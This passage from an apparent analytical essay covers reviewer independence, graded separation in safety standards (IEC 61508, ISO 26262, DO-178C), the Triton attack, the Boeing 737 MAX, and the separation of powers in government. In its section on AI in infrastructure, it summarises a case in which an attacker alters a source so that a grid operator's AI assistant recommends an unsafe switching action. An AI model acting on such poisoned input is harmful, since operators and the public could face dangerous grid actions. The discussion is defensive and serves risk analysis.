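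In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) measured shared errors using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. Asking one model three times and taking the majority barely reduced the losses from error. Open-weight models from different families had less similar judgements, but the average correlation between their underlying scores was still about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical judgements.

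By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is right 80 per cent of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many models would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. Using varied models therefore reduces errors but leaves most of them. The formula assumes that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, so 14 per cent is only a rough guide. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than people's. If so, a procedure that works for human reviewers could give false confidence when applied to AI agents.

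### Unknown probabilities and imperfect reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz assume that an organisation knows how many proposals are bad and how often reviewers miss them. It might estimate the miss rate by planting ordinary errors, but the most harmful proposals are rare, and reviewers may be worse at spotting those. An error in the miss rate matters more than a modest error in L. If reviewers approve 40 per cent of bad proposals instead of 20, the best number of reviewers at L = 1,000 rises from five to eight.

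A few dishonest reviewers do little damage if they act alone. If each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to approve anything, the best number of reviewers at L = 1,000 rises from five to six and the value falls only from 0.61 to 0.58. Organised collusion does much more damage, so Szabo's "required conspiracy" protects a system only if the conspiracy is hard to arrange. If a manager or briber can win over every reviewer in 2 per cent of bad cases, the effect is the same as that of the shared blind spot, and the value turns negative.

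It is also unclear how much harder a second person makes corruption. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) required two people to act together on the briber's side of a laboratory bribery game. The requirement made no difference in a one-shot game but reduced bribes in a repeated one. This is weak evidence for requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule many organisations treat as obvious, though the experiment tested bribers rather than the officials who approve things. Required reviewers can also abuse their veto by demanding something in return for consent, as in Buchanan and Tullock's account of unanimity.

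Reviewers may also be less careful because they expect others to check. Sah and Stiglitz show that under some conditions a reviewer does best to follow their own evidence whatever the others do. However, the proof only allows a reviewer to vote with the evidence or against it, while a tired reviewer can also approve without reading.

At L = 1,000, a fifth reviewer is worth adding only if each reviewer's miss rate, initially 20 per cent, stays below about 26 per cent. If it reaches 40 per cent, the panel loses 0.38 per proposal. Sagan's warning about shirking therefore applies especially to the last reviewer on a long list, who adds little protection even when everyone stays careful.

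Sah adds that people distort what they pass on and pick up one another's mistakes, so even if labour were free, an organisation could not make its decisions perfect by hiring more people.

### Putting harm on one scale

G, L and c must be in the same units for the formula to work. That is easy for a mutual fund but hard for a chemical plant, which has to compare lost production with deaths. Somebody has to decide how much lost production to count as equal to one death, and two sensible people could choose amounts that differ a hundredfold. With the figures in the table, a hundredfold difference would change the best number of reviewers by about three.

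The person who chooses the number of reviewers may not suffer the harm either. Suppose a bad proposal does harm of 1,000, but the firm that approves it bears only a hundredth of that and strangers bear the rest. For the firm, L = 10, so it hires two reviewers. It then gains 0.75 per proposal, while everyone together loses 3.2. A firm can thus choose the level of separation that is best for itself and still have far too little for everyone together, which is a reason for outsiders to set the minimum.

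### If the harm has no limit

A critic could object that someone with enough imagination can always describe a worse disaster. If L has no upper limit, neither does the best number of reviewers, and the formula would justify any amount of separation for almost any activity.

One reply is that extreme harm is a reason to ban proposals outright instead of reviewing them. Under the formula, with perfectly independent reviewers, a ban is better only when L exceeds about 10¹⁶, where the best panel has 24 members. Such a panel would have to miss only about one bad proposal in 60 quadrillion, and no evidence could show that real reviewers are that independent. With a 2 per cent blind spot, a ban is better once L reaches about 320. Extreme harm is therefore a poor argument for a long chain of similar reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz do not reach this conclusion because they assume that some rule for accepting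 projects is profitable, which excludes a ban.

A ban has a value of zero only if refusal does no harm, and it often does. A regulator who rejects a good vaccine during an epidemic may cause as many deaths as one who approves a bad vaccine. If L is 1,000 but a good proposal is worth 100 instead of 1, the best number of reviewers falls back to two. A critic who assumes unlimited harm from approval should allow someone else to assume unlimited harm from refusal, and then the formula gives no answer.

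The expected harm may also be finite, and usable in place of L, if disasters ten times as bad are always more than ten times as rare. If they are less than ten times as rare, the worst imaginable cases make up most of the expected harm, and the objection still holds. Historical records can sometimes show which is true for floods or industrial accidents, but they are little help with a disaster that has never happened.

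The problem is much easier when L is merely unknown. Five reviewers are the best number for any L between about 365 and 1,750, so a designer only has to estimate the harm to within a factor of almost five. Li and Hai likewise suggest choosing a voting threshold that stays best over a plausible range of costs. A designer who remains unsure should usually lean towards more reviewers, because using five where two would be best loses only 0.11 per proposal, compared with 3.8 for using two where five would be best. This holds only if the extra reviewers are reasonably independent and refusing a good proposal does limited harm.

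Designers can also set a ceiling on the probability of a disaster instead of putting a figure on the harm, though choosing the ceiling still requires judging how bad the disaster would be. If each reviewer independently misses a fifth of bad proposals, five reviewers are needed to bring the chance that all of them miss one below one in a thousand, and nine to bring it below one in a million.

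## Severity of failure: graded independence in safety-critical engineering

Engineers who design safety systems for chemical plants, cars and aircraft sort systems into a few grades, mainly by how much harm a failure could do. Each grade has its own rule about who may check the work, and engineers seldom calculate how many reviewers a design needs. These rules are the most explicit existing versions of the claim that severe failures need stronger separation. A higher grade costs more, so designers have a reason to argue for a lower one.

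### Consequence, risk and repetition

Consequence measures only severity, while risk also includes likelihood. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes risk as a combination of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how severe the outcome would be. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A fault that kills one person every ten years and a fault that kills a hundred people every thousand years both kill an average of 0.1 people a year, so they carry the same risk despite having very different consequences.

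In Sah and Stiglitz's formula for the best number of reviewers, the share of bad proposals and the harm from each one matter only through their product, the risk. The formula therefore treats an accident that kills one person every ten years the same as one that kills a hundred every thousand years. But likelihood is often the less reliable half of the estimate. Experience can soon correct an estimate of one accident in ten years, while nobody can check an estimate of one in a thousand years for a plant that opened last spring. Investigators can also learn from the first single death and fix the fault, whereas the rarer accident kills a hundred people the first time it happens.

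Repeated small failures can sometimes be stopped before they do as much harm as a single large one. If a supermarket's software overcharges each customer by a dollar, somebody may notice and stop it after the first thousand customers, long before the total reaches ten million dollars. A dam collapse that does ten million dollars of damage can't be interrupted in this way. The difference disappears if the small failures all happen at once, as when a carmaker sends faulty braking software to a million cars overnight. Approving that update is a single decision with a very large consequence, even though each crash would involve only a few people.

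### A person, a department or an organisation

Many industries have adapted IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. The standard gives each safety function, such as shutting off the flow into a tank when the pressure gets too high, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts only in emergencies must make the accident it guards against at least 10 times less likely, and each further level raises that minimum tenfold, to 10,000 times at SIL 4.

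Somebody other than the builders must then judge whether the system is safe enough, and must do so before the plant becomes dangerous. In its text of the first edition, IEC (1997) sets the minimum independence of this assessor in two tables. One table goes by the harm that would follow if the safety system failed when needed, and covers most phases of the system's life, including the analysis of hazards, installation, operation and later changes. The other goes by SIL and covers the design and construction of the electronics and software. Both have the same pattern:

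| Harm if the system fails (most phases) | SIL (design and construction) | Minimum assessor, familiar design | Minimum assessor, complex or novel design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| One death, or serious permanent injury | 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
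| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

The first two columns are alternatives. A system that could prevent several deaths doesn't automatically have SIL 3, because the SIL also depends on how often the danger arises and what other protection exists. If one system performs several safety functions, the function with the highest SIL determines who may assess the system.

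A companion volume, IEC (1997), defines an independent person as someone who takes no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. This person may still share a manager with the designers. An independent department is separate from the departments doing the work, and an independent organisation must also have separate management and resources. A large firm can use its own safety organisation if that organisation is managed and funded separately, while a small firm may have to hire outsiders even to meet the requirement for an independent department.

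The two middle grades each have two possible minimums. The higher one tends to apply if the firm lacks experience with similar designs or the design is complex, novel or far from any standard pattern. These factors make it more likely that the designers have overlooked something, though they don't make an accident worse. The scheme therefore grades mainly by severity in one table and adjusts for the chance of error in both tables.

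A firm could depart from the 1997 minimums if it wrote down its reasons. The 2010 edition is firmer. Its table, as reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, labels some kinds of assessor "insufficient". Yokogawa, an engineering company that sells assessments, adds that a department is preferable to a person at SIL 2. The 1997 text goes further when the higher minimum applies, because the lower one then counts as not recommended.

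Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes the grades of independence as protection against self-confirmation bias as well as technical error. Intertek sells assessments, so it has an interest in finding that firms need them, but its account of what goes wrong is plausible. It says firms often discover late in a project, when reporting lines are already hard to change, that their assessor has become part of the delivery team.

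Assessors have strong rights to information but less power to stop a project. They must have access to everyone involved and to all relevant documents and equipment, so they need not rely on the designers' summary. They recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and both they and the managers whose work they assess must approve the assessment plan. When the consequences of failure are more severe, assessors are more independent of the designers but have no more power to stop the project.

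Independence does not guarantee a thorough review. According to Lundteigen, an assessment typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and a day or two on site, and they spot-check the main documents instead of reading everything. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) advises an assessor who meets a defensive team to take "a less critical, and more understanding and helpful approach". That may be the best way to get honest answers, but it also shows that the people being assessed can put pressure on an assessor they don't employ.

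CDC guidance for mining machinery in the US adapts the same table for SIL 1 to 3. It extends the rule to later modifications, which an assessor with the right degree of independence should approve before anyone makes them. It also recommends yearly and half-yearly follow-up assessments at SIL 2, and recommends the half-yearly ones more strongly at SIL 3. Years of small repairs and software updates can easily weaken a separation that was strong when the machine left the factory.

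### What cars and aircraft grade differently

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses grades A to D, with D the most demanding. The grade depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often drivers are in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily they can control the car when it happens. A fault that could kill may therefore get any of these grades, or none.

For the overall safety assessment, the standard has no independence requirement at grade A. At B it recommends an assessor other than the person who produced the work. At C the assessor must not report to the same direct superior as that person, and at D the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Even at D the assessor can work for the carmaker, so the requirement is weaker than that of IEC 61508 at SIL 4, which is for an independent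 organisation.

The grade also doesn't reflect how many cars carry the component, because under ISO 26262 engineers may not count them when they estimate exposure. A fault in a sports car that sells 500 copies gets the same grade as an otherwise identical fault in a family car that sells two million. This makes sense for protecting each driver equally, but the grade understates the consequences of releasing software to a whole fleet.

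DO-178C is the main standard for airliner software. It lists objectives, such as checking that the source code meets its requirements, and specifies which of them need independence. How many objectives apply, and how many of those need independence, depends on the worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
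|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Between levels C and A, the number of objectives rises by only 9, but the number that need independence rises by 25. So at the top of the scale, greater severity adds few tasks and mostly changes who must do the existing ones. The independence required is modest, since a colleague who didn't write the code can verify it, and sometimes a software tool can do so instead.

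IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems, distinguishes three kinds of independence that the other standards tend to combine. Technical independence means that the reviewers had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the reviewers' budget. IEEE 1012 associates the fullest form of all three with its highest integrity level, where a failure could kill people.

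A rule that requires only a different person would allow a friend at the next desk or an outside expert whose contract the project manager can cancel.

### Why a plant keeps its safety system apart

Refineries and chemical plants have an ordinary control system, which continuously adjusts flows, temperatures and levels, and a safety system that acts when ordinary control fails. They keep the two separate, following IEC 61511, an adaptation of IEC 61508. In guidance on the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) explains why, using the example of a sensor that measures the liquid level in a vessel.

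Suppose the sensor fails and shows a low level. The ordinary controller opens the inlet valve, and the vessel fills. If the safety system uses the same sensor, it also reads a low level and does nothing, so the vessel overflows. A single fault has caused the emergency and disabled the protection against it. A safety system with its own sensor would detect the high level and shut the inlet valve.

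A correct sensor reading is useless if the safety system relies on the same valve as the ordinary controller and that valve has stuck open. Plants therefore generally give the safety system its own sensors, valves or other final devices, decision-making computers, and wiring. The IEC considers a shared sensor or valve difficult to justify even at SIL 1, and expects separate ones at SIL 2 and above.

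Strong separation between safety functions and ordinary controls can also make the ordinary controls faster and cheaper to change. Operators often want to change these controls to make the plant more efficient. If the same computer also ran the safety functions, every change would have to go through the strict procedures for safety equipment. Keeping the functions apart confines those procedures to a small part of the plant.

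A plant can still send the ordinary controller a copy of the safety sensor's reading, which helps operators notice when that sensor and the controller's own sensor disagree. The copy goes through an isolating device, so a fault in the controller can't spread back to the safety system.

How different the equipment should be is less obvious. Using the same make on both sides leaves the plant open to common-cause failures, but maintenance staff make fewer mistakes with equipment they know. The IEC accepts identical technology up to SIL 3 if engineers deal with the shared causes of failure, and considers different technologies especially useful at SIL 3 and 4.

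One of its examples shows why a simple, less reliable backup may add more protection than a second copy of a good safety system. A system that fails on 3.05 occasions in 10,000 makes an accident about 3,300 times less likely. Multiplying the figures for two copies suggests a reduction of about 11 million times, but IEC warns against this. If just 2 per cent of their failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor model gives a reduction of only about 160,000 times. Adding a simple relay circuit instead, which fails on 77 occasions in 10,000, would in theory give about 430,000 times. Shared causes would lower that figure too, but probably by much less, because a relay and a computer have little in common.

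### Boundaries against an attacker

An attacker, unlike a fault, looks for a way around a boundary. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* points out that a person or a malicious program could block a safety system's sensors or change its instructions so that it omits a necessary action.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant's network into zones whose equipment has the same security needs. Communication between zones passes through defined channels called conduits, which the operator can monitor and restrict. Safety equipment should have its own zone, and if an operator cannot separate it, the whole mixed zone has to meet the security needs of the safety equipment. The standard's security levels are ranked by the strength of the threat they protect against, from accidental misuse to skilled attackers with extensive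 resources. Engineers choose the level partly based on the consequences of a successful attack.

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, bases its requirement for separation of duties on the severity of possible harm. Agencies rate the possible harm to an information system as low, moderate or high, and only the moderate and high baselines include separation of duties. A stricter control, which requires two people to approve certain actions, is in none of the baselines, so agencies must decide for themselves when to add it. The baselines therefore don't distinguish high-impact systems that need only separate roles from those that also need two-person approval.

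In 2017 attackers crossed the boundary protecting the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They reached a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers, and installed malware, later named Triton, on the controllers. The security company FireEye reported that some controllers detected an inconsistency and went into a safe state, which shut down the plant. Nobody was hurt. Triton was the first publicly known malware aimed at this kind of safety system.

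The plant had separate safety controllers, but an attacker could still reach them through the network and the workstation. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. Like the root key's published PIN, that barrier was nominal. The shutdown also shows the value of a safety system that fails to a safe state, though operators can't rely on that design against an attacker who makes no mistakes.

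### AI in infrastructure control

Operators of power grids and other infrastructure have begun to use AI for maintenance planning, fault detection and control. Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI in safety functions. One of her reasons is that engineers write an explicit specification for an ordinary safety program, whereas a trained model's specification lies partly in its training data. An assessor from another organisation therefore has less to check the system against, and making the assessor more independent of the designers does not solve that problem. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes some ways to use AI in or around safety functions, including adding a conventional safety system that limits what the AI can do.

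*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes four arrangements for using AI in critical infrastructure. An AI system may act alone within fixed limits, act while a person watches and can intervene, wait for a person's approval, or work within goals and limits that people set for a crisis. The paper recommends prior approval for decisions whose errors could do major physical, social or environmental harm, such as how to reconfigure a network when restoring service.

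But Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI balance electrical loads without human involvement, because a person is too slow to stop a failure that spreads in milliseconds. The consequences can be just as great as in the cases that need approval, but requiring approval here would guarantee failure. The separation therefore has to come earlier, when people who don't operate the system set its limits and test its fallback. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not test whether the four arrangements prevent accidents.

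Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that a compromised AI supply chain can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same risks. In their example, an attacker alters a source that an electricity company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired, rushed operator may approve it. If the grid operator's safety assessor consulted the same assistant, the second opinion would contain the same error despite coming from another organisation.

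Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's authority, connections and possible harm, and providing for both human approval and a way to undo the system's actions. This approach reduces the consequences of a failure instead of adding checks to match them. An assistant that can only read maintenance records needs much weaker separation than one that can open circuit breakers.

### How a grade can fall

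Suppose overpressure in a vessel would cause an explosion that kills several workers, and that the company will tolerate one such explosion in 20,000 years. Its engineers estimate that without a safety system there would be one every ten years. The safety function must make the explosion 2,000 times less likely, so it needs SIL 3.

If the engineers decide that better controls would reduce the frequency to once in 50 years, the function needs only a 400-fold improvement, which is SIL 2. If they then add an alarm and assume that an operator will respond correctly nine times in ten, the function needs only a 40-fold improvement, which is SIL 1. IEC allows a company to claim up to a tenfold improvement from an operator's response without meeting the full standard, provided that the operator has training, clear instructions and enough time. Although the explosion would kill just as many people,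 one independent person may now assess the function's design instead of a separate department or organisation.

Each adjustment may be right, and good controls and alarms save lives, but a small change in an uncertain estimate can save a company a lot of money. If the original estimate was correct and the operator misses half the alarms, a SIL 1 function that works 39 times in 40 would allow an explosion about every 800 years, 25 times as often as the company will tolerate.

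The first table in IEC 61508 partly protects against this. It sets the assessor's required independence by potential harm rather than by SIL, so the analysis that sets the SIL still needs an assessor from a separate department or organisation when several people could die. A low estimate of likelihood can't reduce the independence of the people who check it. This protection works only if the company rates the harm honestly, and the 1997 text leaves each industry to define its own classes of harm.

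Assessing a system late can also weaken the check. The 61508 Association places a review of the hazard analysis and the SIL before detailed design begins. Lundteigen notes that IEC 61511 does not require this early assessment, although it does require one just before start-up. The 61508 Association finds that operators often plan only the later one. By then the company has bought and installed its equipment, so replacing it will be expensive if the assessor thinks a SIL 1 function should have been SIL 3.

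### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a mistaken grade is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. It moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

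Aircraft makers rate failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. It had tested their response in a simulator, but without the warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

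The rating affected the design. Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor at a time, and Indonesian accident investigators noted that a "major" rating did not require the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher one would have. During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail, from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. The US transport department's inspector general found that important certification engineers at the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did not know of the change.

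Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work. US law lets the FAA delegate certification tasks to selected staff of a manufacturer, who act on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing's staff. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA's limited involvement and knowledge had left it unable to assess Boeing's work on MCAS independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated staff.

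Some evidence points to pressure on the classification itself. A 2020 report by the majority staff of a US House committee describes a 2013 Boeing meeting at which employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing function. They expected that calling it a new function could bring more certification work and pilot training. The discussion concerned novelty rather than severity, but the effect was similar because novel functions attract closer scrutiny.

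Delegation made the mistaken rating harder to correct. Regulators with limited staff reasonably concentrate on the functions that look most dangerous, so a function rated too low gets less of the scrutiny that might reveal the mistake. The international panel thought that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a special review of its unusual use of the tail.

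A fully independent regulator might not have changed the rating. Boeing's assumption about how pilots respond was consistent with FAA guidance, so an independent reviewer who used that guidance could have made the same assumption and approved the same rating. A simulator test in which ordinary airline pilots faced all the warnings would have checked the assumption more directly than a second reviewer's approval.

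Since Congress changed the rules in 2020, the FAA has had to review a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain findings about critical design features. This focuses independent review on the weakest part of the severity rating and leaves the more routine work to company staff.

### Protecting the grade

As a more general safeguard, ISO 26262 requires someone with the highest degree of independence to review the analysis that sets the grade, even if it concludes that the component needs no safety grade. This avoids the circularity in the 737 MAX case, because a low grade doesn't exempt the analysis behind it from review. However, the reviewer may still be a colleague from another department who has the same interest in getting the car to market on time.

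An industry can also set minimum grades in advance. Offshore Norge (2020) publishes minimum SIL requirements for Norwegian offshore oil and gas, along with a procedure for handling departures from them. An engineer on one project then can't lower the grade of a common safety function just by making optimistic assumptions. The drawbacks are that some functions will have a higher grade than they need, and that a list based on familiar equipment is less useful for a novel function like MCAS.

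A company has a strong reason to keep a function's rating just below the threshold where the requirement changes from one assessor to a separate organisation. Smaller increases in required independence between grades would weaken that reason. A regulator could also pick a few low-rated functions at random each year and have outsiders rate them again. If the second ratings were usually higher, that would be evidence of systematic under-rating, which a review of only the highest grades could not reveal.

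### Evidence about accidents

No study seems to have compared accidents in similar systems with different degrees of independent assessment. The grades rest mainly on engineering judgement and investigations of past failures. In *Out of Control*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents involving control systems and traced 15 (44 per cent) mainly to errors in the specification. Another seven came mainly from changes made after the system had entered service.

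These figures support having an assessor who questions the requirements. The 61508 Association explains that ordinary validation only checks the finished system against its specification, so it can't reveal that the specification is wrong. With MCAS, for example, the software largely did what Boeing had specified. But the 34 incidents are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they don't show how many other errors assessors caught, or whether assessors from another organisation caught more.

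Long-term operating records are also hard to interpret. A SIL 3 system differs from a SIL 1 system in its hardware, testing and programming methods as well as in its assessor, so a better safety record wouldn't show which difference was responsible. Good records take a long time to accumulate. The CDC guidance recommends 30,000 hours without a hazardous failure before mining equipment can rely on its service history at SIL 3. By the usual statistical rule, 30,000 such hours show only that hazardous failures happen less often than about once in 10,000 hours (14 months of continuous use), with 95 per cent confidence.

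Researchers could compare degrees of independence at SIL 2, where some projects use an independent person and others an independent department. Projects that use a department tend to be more complex, so simply counting later faults would be misleading. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving the same design, with known errors, to assessors inside and outside the company that made it. Companies such as Intertek and Yokogawa may already have useful records of what their assessors find, but they also sell independent assessment, so they have an interest in the study's result.

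## Concentration of control: separation in national government

A US president can pardon a convicted fraudster without anyone's approval. The Council of the European Union, where ministers from 27 governments meet, can impose sanctions that shut a country's banks out of European markets, but any one government can veto them. Mistaken sanctions would harm far more people than a mistaken pardon, but control over the pardon is more concentrated because one person can grant it.

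### Counting the people who could refuse

One way to measure concentration of control is to count the independent parties who have to cooperate before something can happen. Control can be highly concentrated even in a large body, such as a parliament whose 600 members all vote as their leader tells them. Any party whose cooperation is necessary could refuse, so concentration, unlike severity, affects how likely a bad decision is to take effect.

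An official can have concentrated control over some decisions but not others. The president can grant pardons alone, but needs a majority of the Senate to appoint a judge and two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty. It is therefore more useful to ask how concentrated control is over a particular decision than whether the presidency is too strong.

Few outsiders can refuse to go along with a national government or repair the damage it does. A customer who distrusts a bank can switch to another or sue, but a citizen who distrusts the state can't easily move to another country, and the courts and police that would handle a complaint are part of the state. The divisions inside a government therefore have to provide checks and remedies that competitors and courts provide against a firm.

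### Montesquieu's and Madison's argument

The classic case for dividing a government comes from the French writer Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), and from James Madison, in numbers 47, 48 and 51 of *The Federalist* (1788), a series of essays urging New Yorkers to accept the proposed US Constitution. Their combined argument has five steps:

1. People who have power tend to use it until something stops them.
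2. If the same people make the laws and carry them out, they can make oppressive laws and apply them oppressively. If they also judge cases, a victim has nobody to appeal to.
3. Elections are the main safeguard, but they aren't enough, because an elected assembly can be oppressive too.
4. Writing down the limits of each branch isn't enough either, because a strong branch can ignore them.
5. Each branch therefore needs both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others.

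Madison supported the claim about written limits with examples from the American states. The constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania required separate branches, yet both states' legislatures had repeatedly made decisions that belonged to courts or governors. These examples are good evidence that written limits can fail, though Madison chose them to argue for a particular constitution.

Madison's argument is weakest on motives. He expected officials to defend their own branch because their ambitions depended on its power. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties changed this. A member of Congress whose career depends on the president's popularity has little reason to resist the president. The branches still have their legal powers, but they use them to check each other much more when different parties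 control them.

The Federalist essays differ on whether the argument supports a fixed rule or a graded one. In Federalist No. 47, Madison answered critics who said that the Constitution mixed the branches, for example by letting the president veto laws. He replied that Montesquieu had objected only to one branch holding the *whole* power of another, which is a fixed limit rather than a matter of degree.

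In Federalist No. 51, Madison argued that the stronger a branch is, the more it should be divided, because the means of defence should be "commensurate to the danger of attack". He thought the legislature was the most dangerous branch in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers elected in different ways and strengthen the weaker executive. Anyone who thinks the executive is now the most dangerous branch can use the same reasoning to argue for dividing the executive instead.

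Montesquieu also compared how far different governments separated their powers. He thought most European kingdoms had moderate governments because their kings, who held the legislative and executive powers, left judging to others. The Ottoman sultan, he claimed, held all three powers and was a despot. He knew the Ottoman Empire mainly from travellers' accounts, so this is a poor test. Venice is a more useful case because it had separate councils for the three powers. He still considered them almost a single power because their members all came from the same nobility, a problem reliability engineers would call a common-cause failure.

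Together, the essays support a minimum division of power that every constitution should meet, and more division wherever power is greatest. They don't provide a way to measure how much more is needed.

### When two bodies are worse than one

Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini examined the argument mathematically in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). In their model, politicians want to keep public money for themselves, and voters can punish them only by voting them out. Dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps voters in this model if both have to agree on policy, but can hurt them if each can spend without the other's consent.

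A simplified version shows why. Suppose taxes can raise at most 100 a year, and politicians value next year's money at 80 per cent of this year's. A single ruler can take all 100 now and lose office, or take a smaller amount r every year and stay. The second choice is worth

> r + 0.8r + 0.64r + … = 5r

so the ruler behaves only if 5r is at least 100. Voters have to tolerate the loss of 20 a year, because a ruler who expected less would take everything and leave.

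Now suppose two bodies can each draw on the treasury without the other. Either can seize whatever the other leaves, so each behaves only if 5r is at least 100 − r. Each must then receive 16.7, and the voters lose 33.3 instead of 20, because they have to pay two bodies to behave and each has nearly as much to steal as the single ruler had.

The result changes if one body sets the total budget, the other proposes how to divide it, and both must consent. The body that sets the total gains nothing by raising it, since the other would keep the extra. So it asks only for what public services cost, say 48, plus r, the amount of theft voters tolerate. The other body can steal no more than that total, so it behaves if 5r is at least 48 + r. The smallest r that meets this condition is 12.

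| Arrangement | Public money lost each year |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 |
| Two bodies, each able to spend alone | 33.3 |
| Two bodies that must agree, one setting the total and the other dividing it | 12 |

Giving two bodies the power to spend does not reduce concentration if each can spend alone. One body's consent is still enough to take the money, and there are now two that could give it. Sagan's warning about extra guards at nuclear sites follows the same reasoning.

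The benefit of requiring agreement depends on the two bodies having conflicting interests, a weakness the model shares with Madison's essay. If the bodies could make a reliable deal to raise the budget to 100 and share the proceeds, they would act like a single ruler, and voters would again lose 20. A shared party leadership is one way to make such a deal.

Persson, Roland and Tabellini add that the conflict can help voters learn what politicians know, since each body has a reason to expose the other. But the model omits much of what makes real governments difficult. Its voters can all follow the same rule for dismissing politicians, and its politicians disagree about money rather than about what would be good for the country. Two honest bodies with different beliefs may block a useful law for years, and the table does not include that loss.

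### The parliamentary counterexample

In a parliamentary system, the legislature chooses the government and can dismiss it, and ministers usually sit in the legislature. In *The English Constitution* (1867), Walter Bagehot called the near-complete fusion of executive and legislative powers the "efficient secret" of British government. A British prime minister with a secure majority can usually get a bill through the House of Commons, and the House of Lords can delay most bills but not stop them.

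Canada, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands and many other stable democracies fuse the legislature and the executive, so guarding against concentrated control doesn't seem to require a strong division between these two branches. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and colleagues estimated that parliamentary democracies last about 70 years on average and presidential ones about 20. José Antonio Cheibub later argued that presidential systems were more fragile mainly because many of them arose in countries with a history of military rule. Even if he is right, the figures don't support the idea that fusing the two branches makes democracies collapse.

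Defenders of separation point to other restraints, such as the courts. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Boris Johnson's government had unlawfully suspended Parliament, and Parliament met again the next day. Britain has also separated its judges further from its politicians. Until the reforms of 2005, the Lord Chancellor sat in the cabinet, headed the judiciary and presided over the House of Lords, which contained the country's highest court.

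Elections and the threat of dismissal also restrain governments. A prime minister needs the support of a majority of MPs, who can withdraw it at any time. Johnson and Liz Truss resigned in 2022 after losing the support of their own party's MPs. Removing a US president, by contrast, takes a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Measured by how many people must cooperate with the leader, a prime minister who leads a quarrelsome coalition may have less concentrated control than a president with a loyal party.

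Permanent civil servants provide expertise and records that ministers can't easily replace. Finally, politicians follow conventions, which are rules that no court enforces. For example, ministers do not tell prosecutors whom to charge. Conventions take no resources to operate, but they work only while breaking them is embarrassing.

Hungary shows that one party can weaken several of these restraints at once. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party and its ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without any other party's support. They enlarged the constitutional court and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which let them replace many senior judges. The EU's highest court ruled the lower retirement age unlawful in 2012, but many of the judges had already left.

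New Zealand is a harder case for defenders of separation. From 1951 until 1996 it had a single-chamber parliament, an electoral system that usually gave one party a majority, and courts with no power to strike down laws. It remained a free country, though critics complained that governments rushed laws through. In 1993 voters chose a proportional electoral system, which made single-party majorities much rarer.

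Parliamentary systems therefore refute any rule that the executive and the legislature must always be separate, but not the broader claim that concentrated control calls for strong separation somewhere. If any court, election or custom can count as that separation, though, no stable country could be evidence against the claim, so its supporters should say in advance which restraints count. They could predict, for example, that governments with a single-party majority and weak courts will abuse their power more often than other parliamentary governments, which fits Hungary but not New Zealand.

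### Separate careers for politicians and officials

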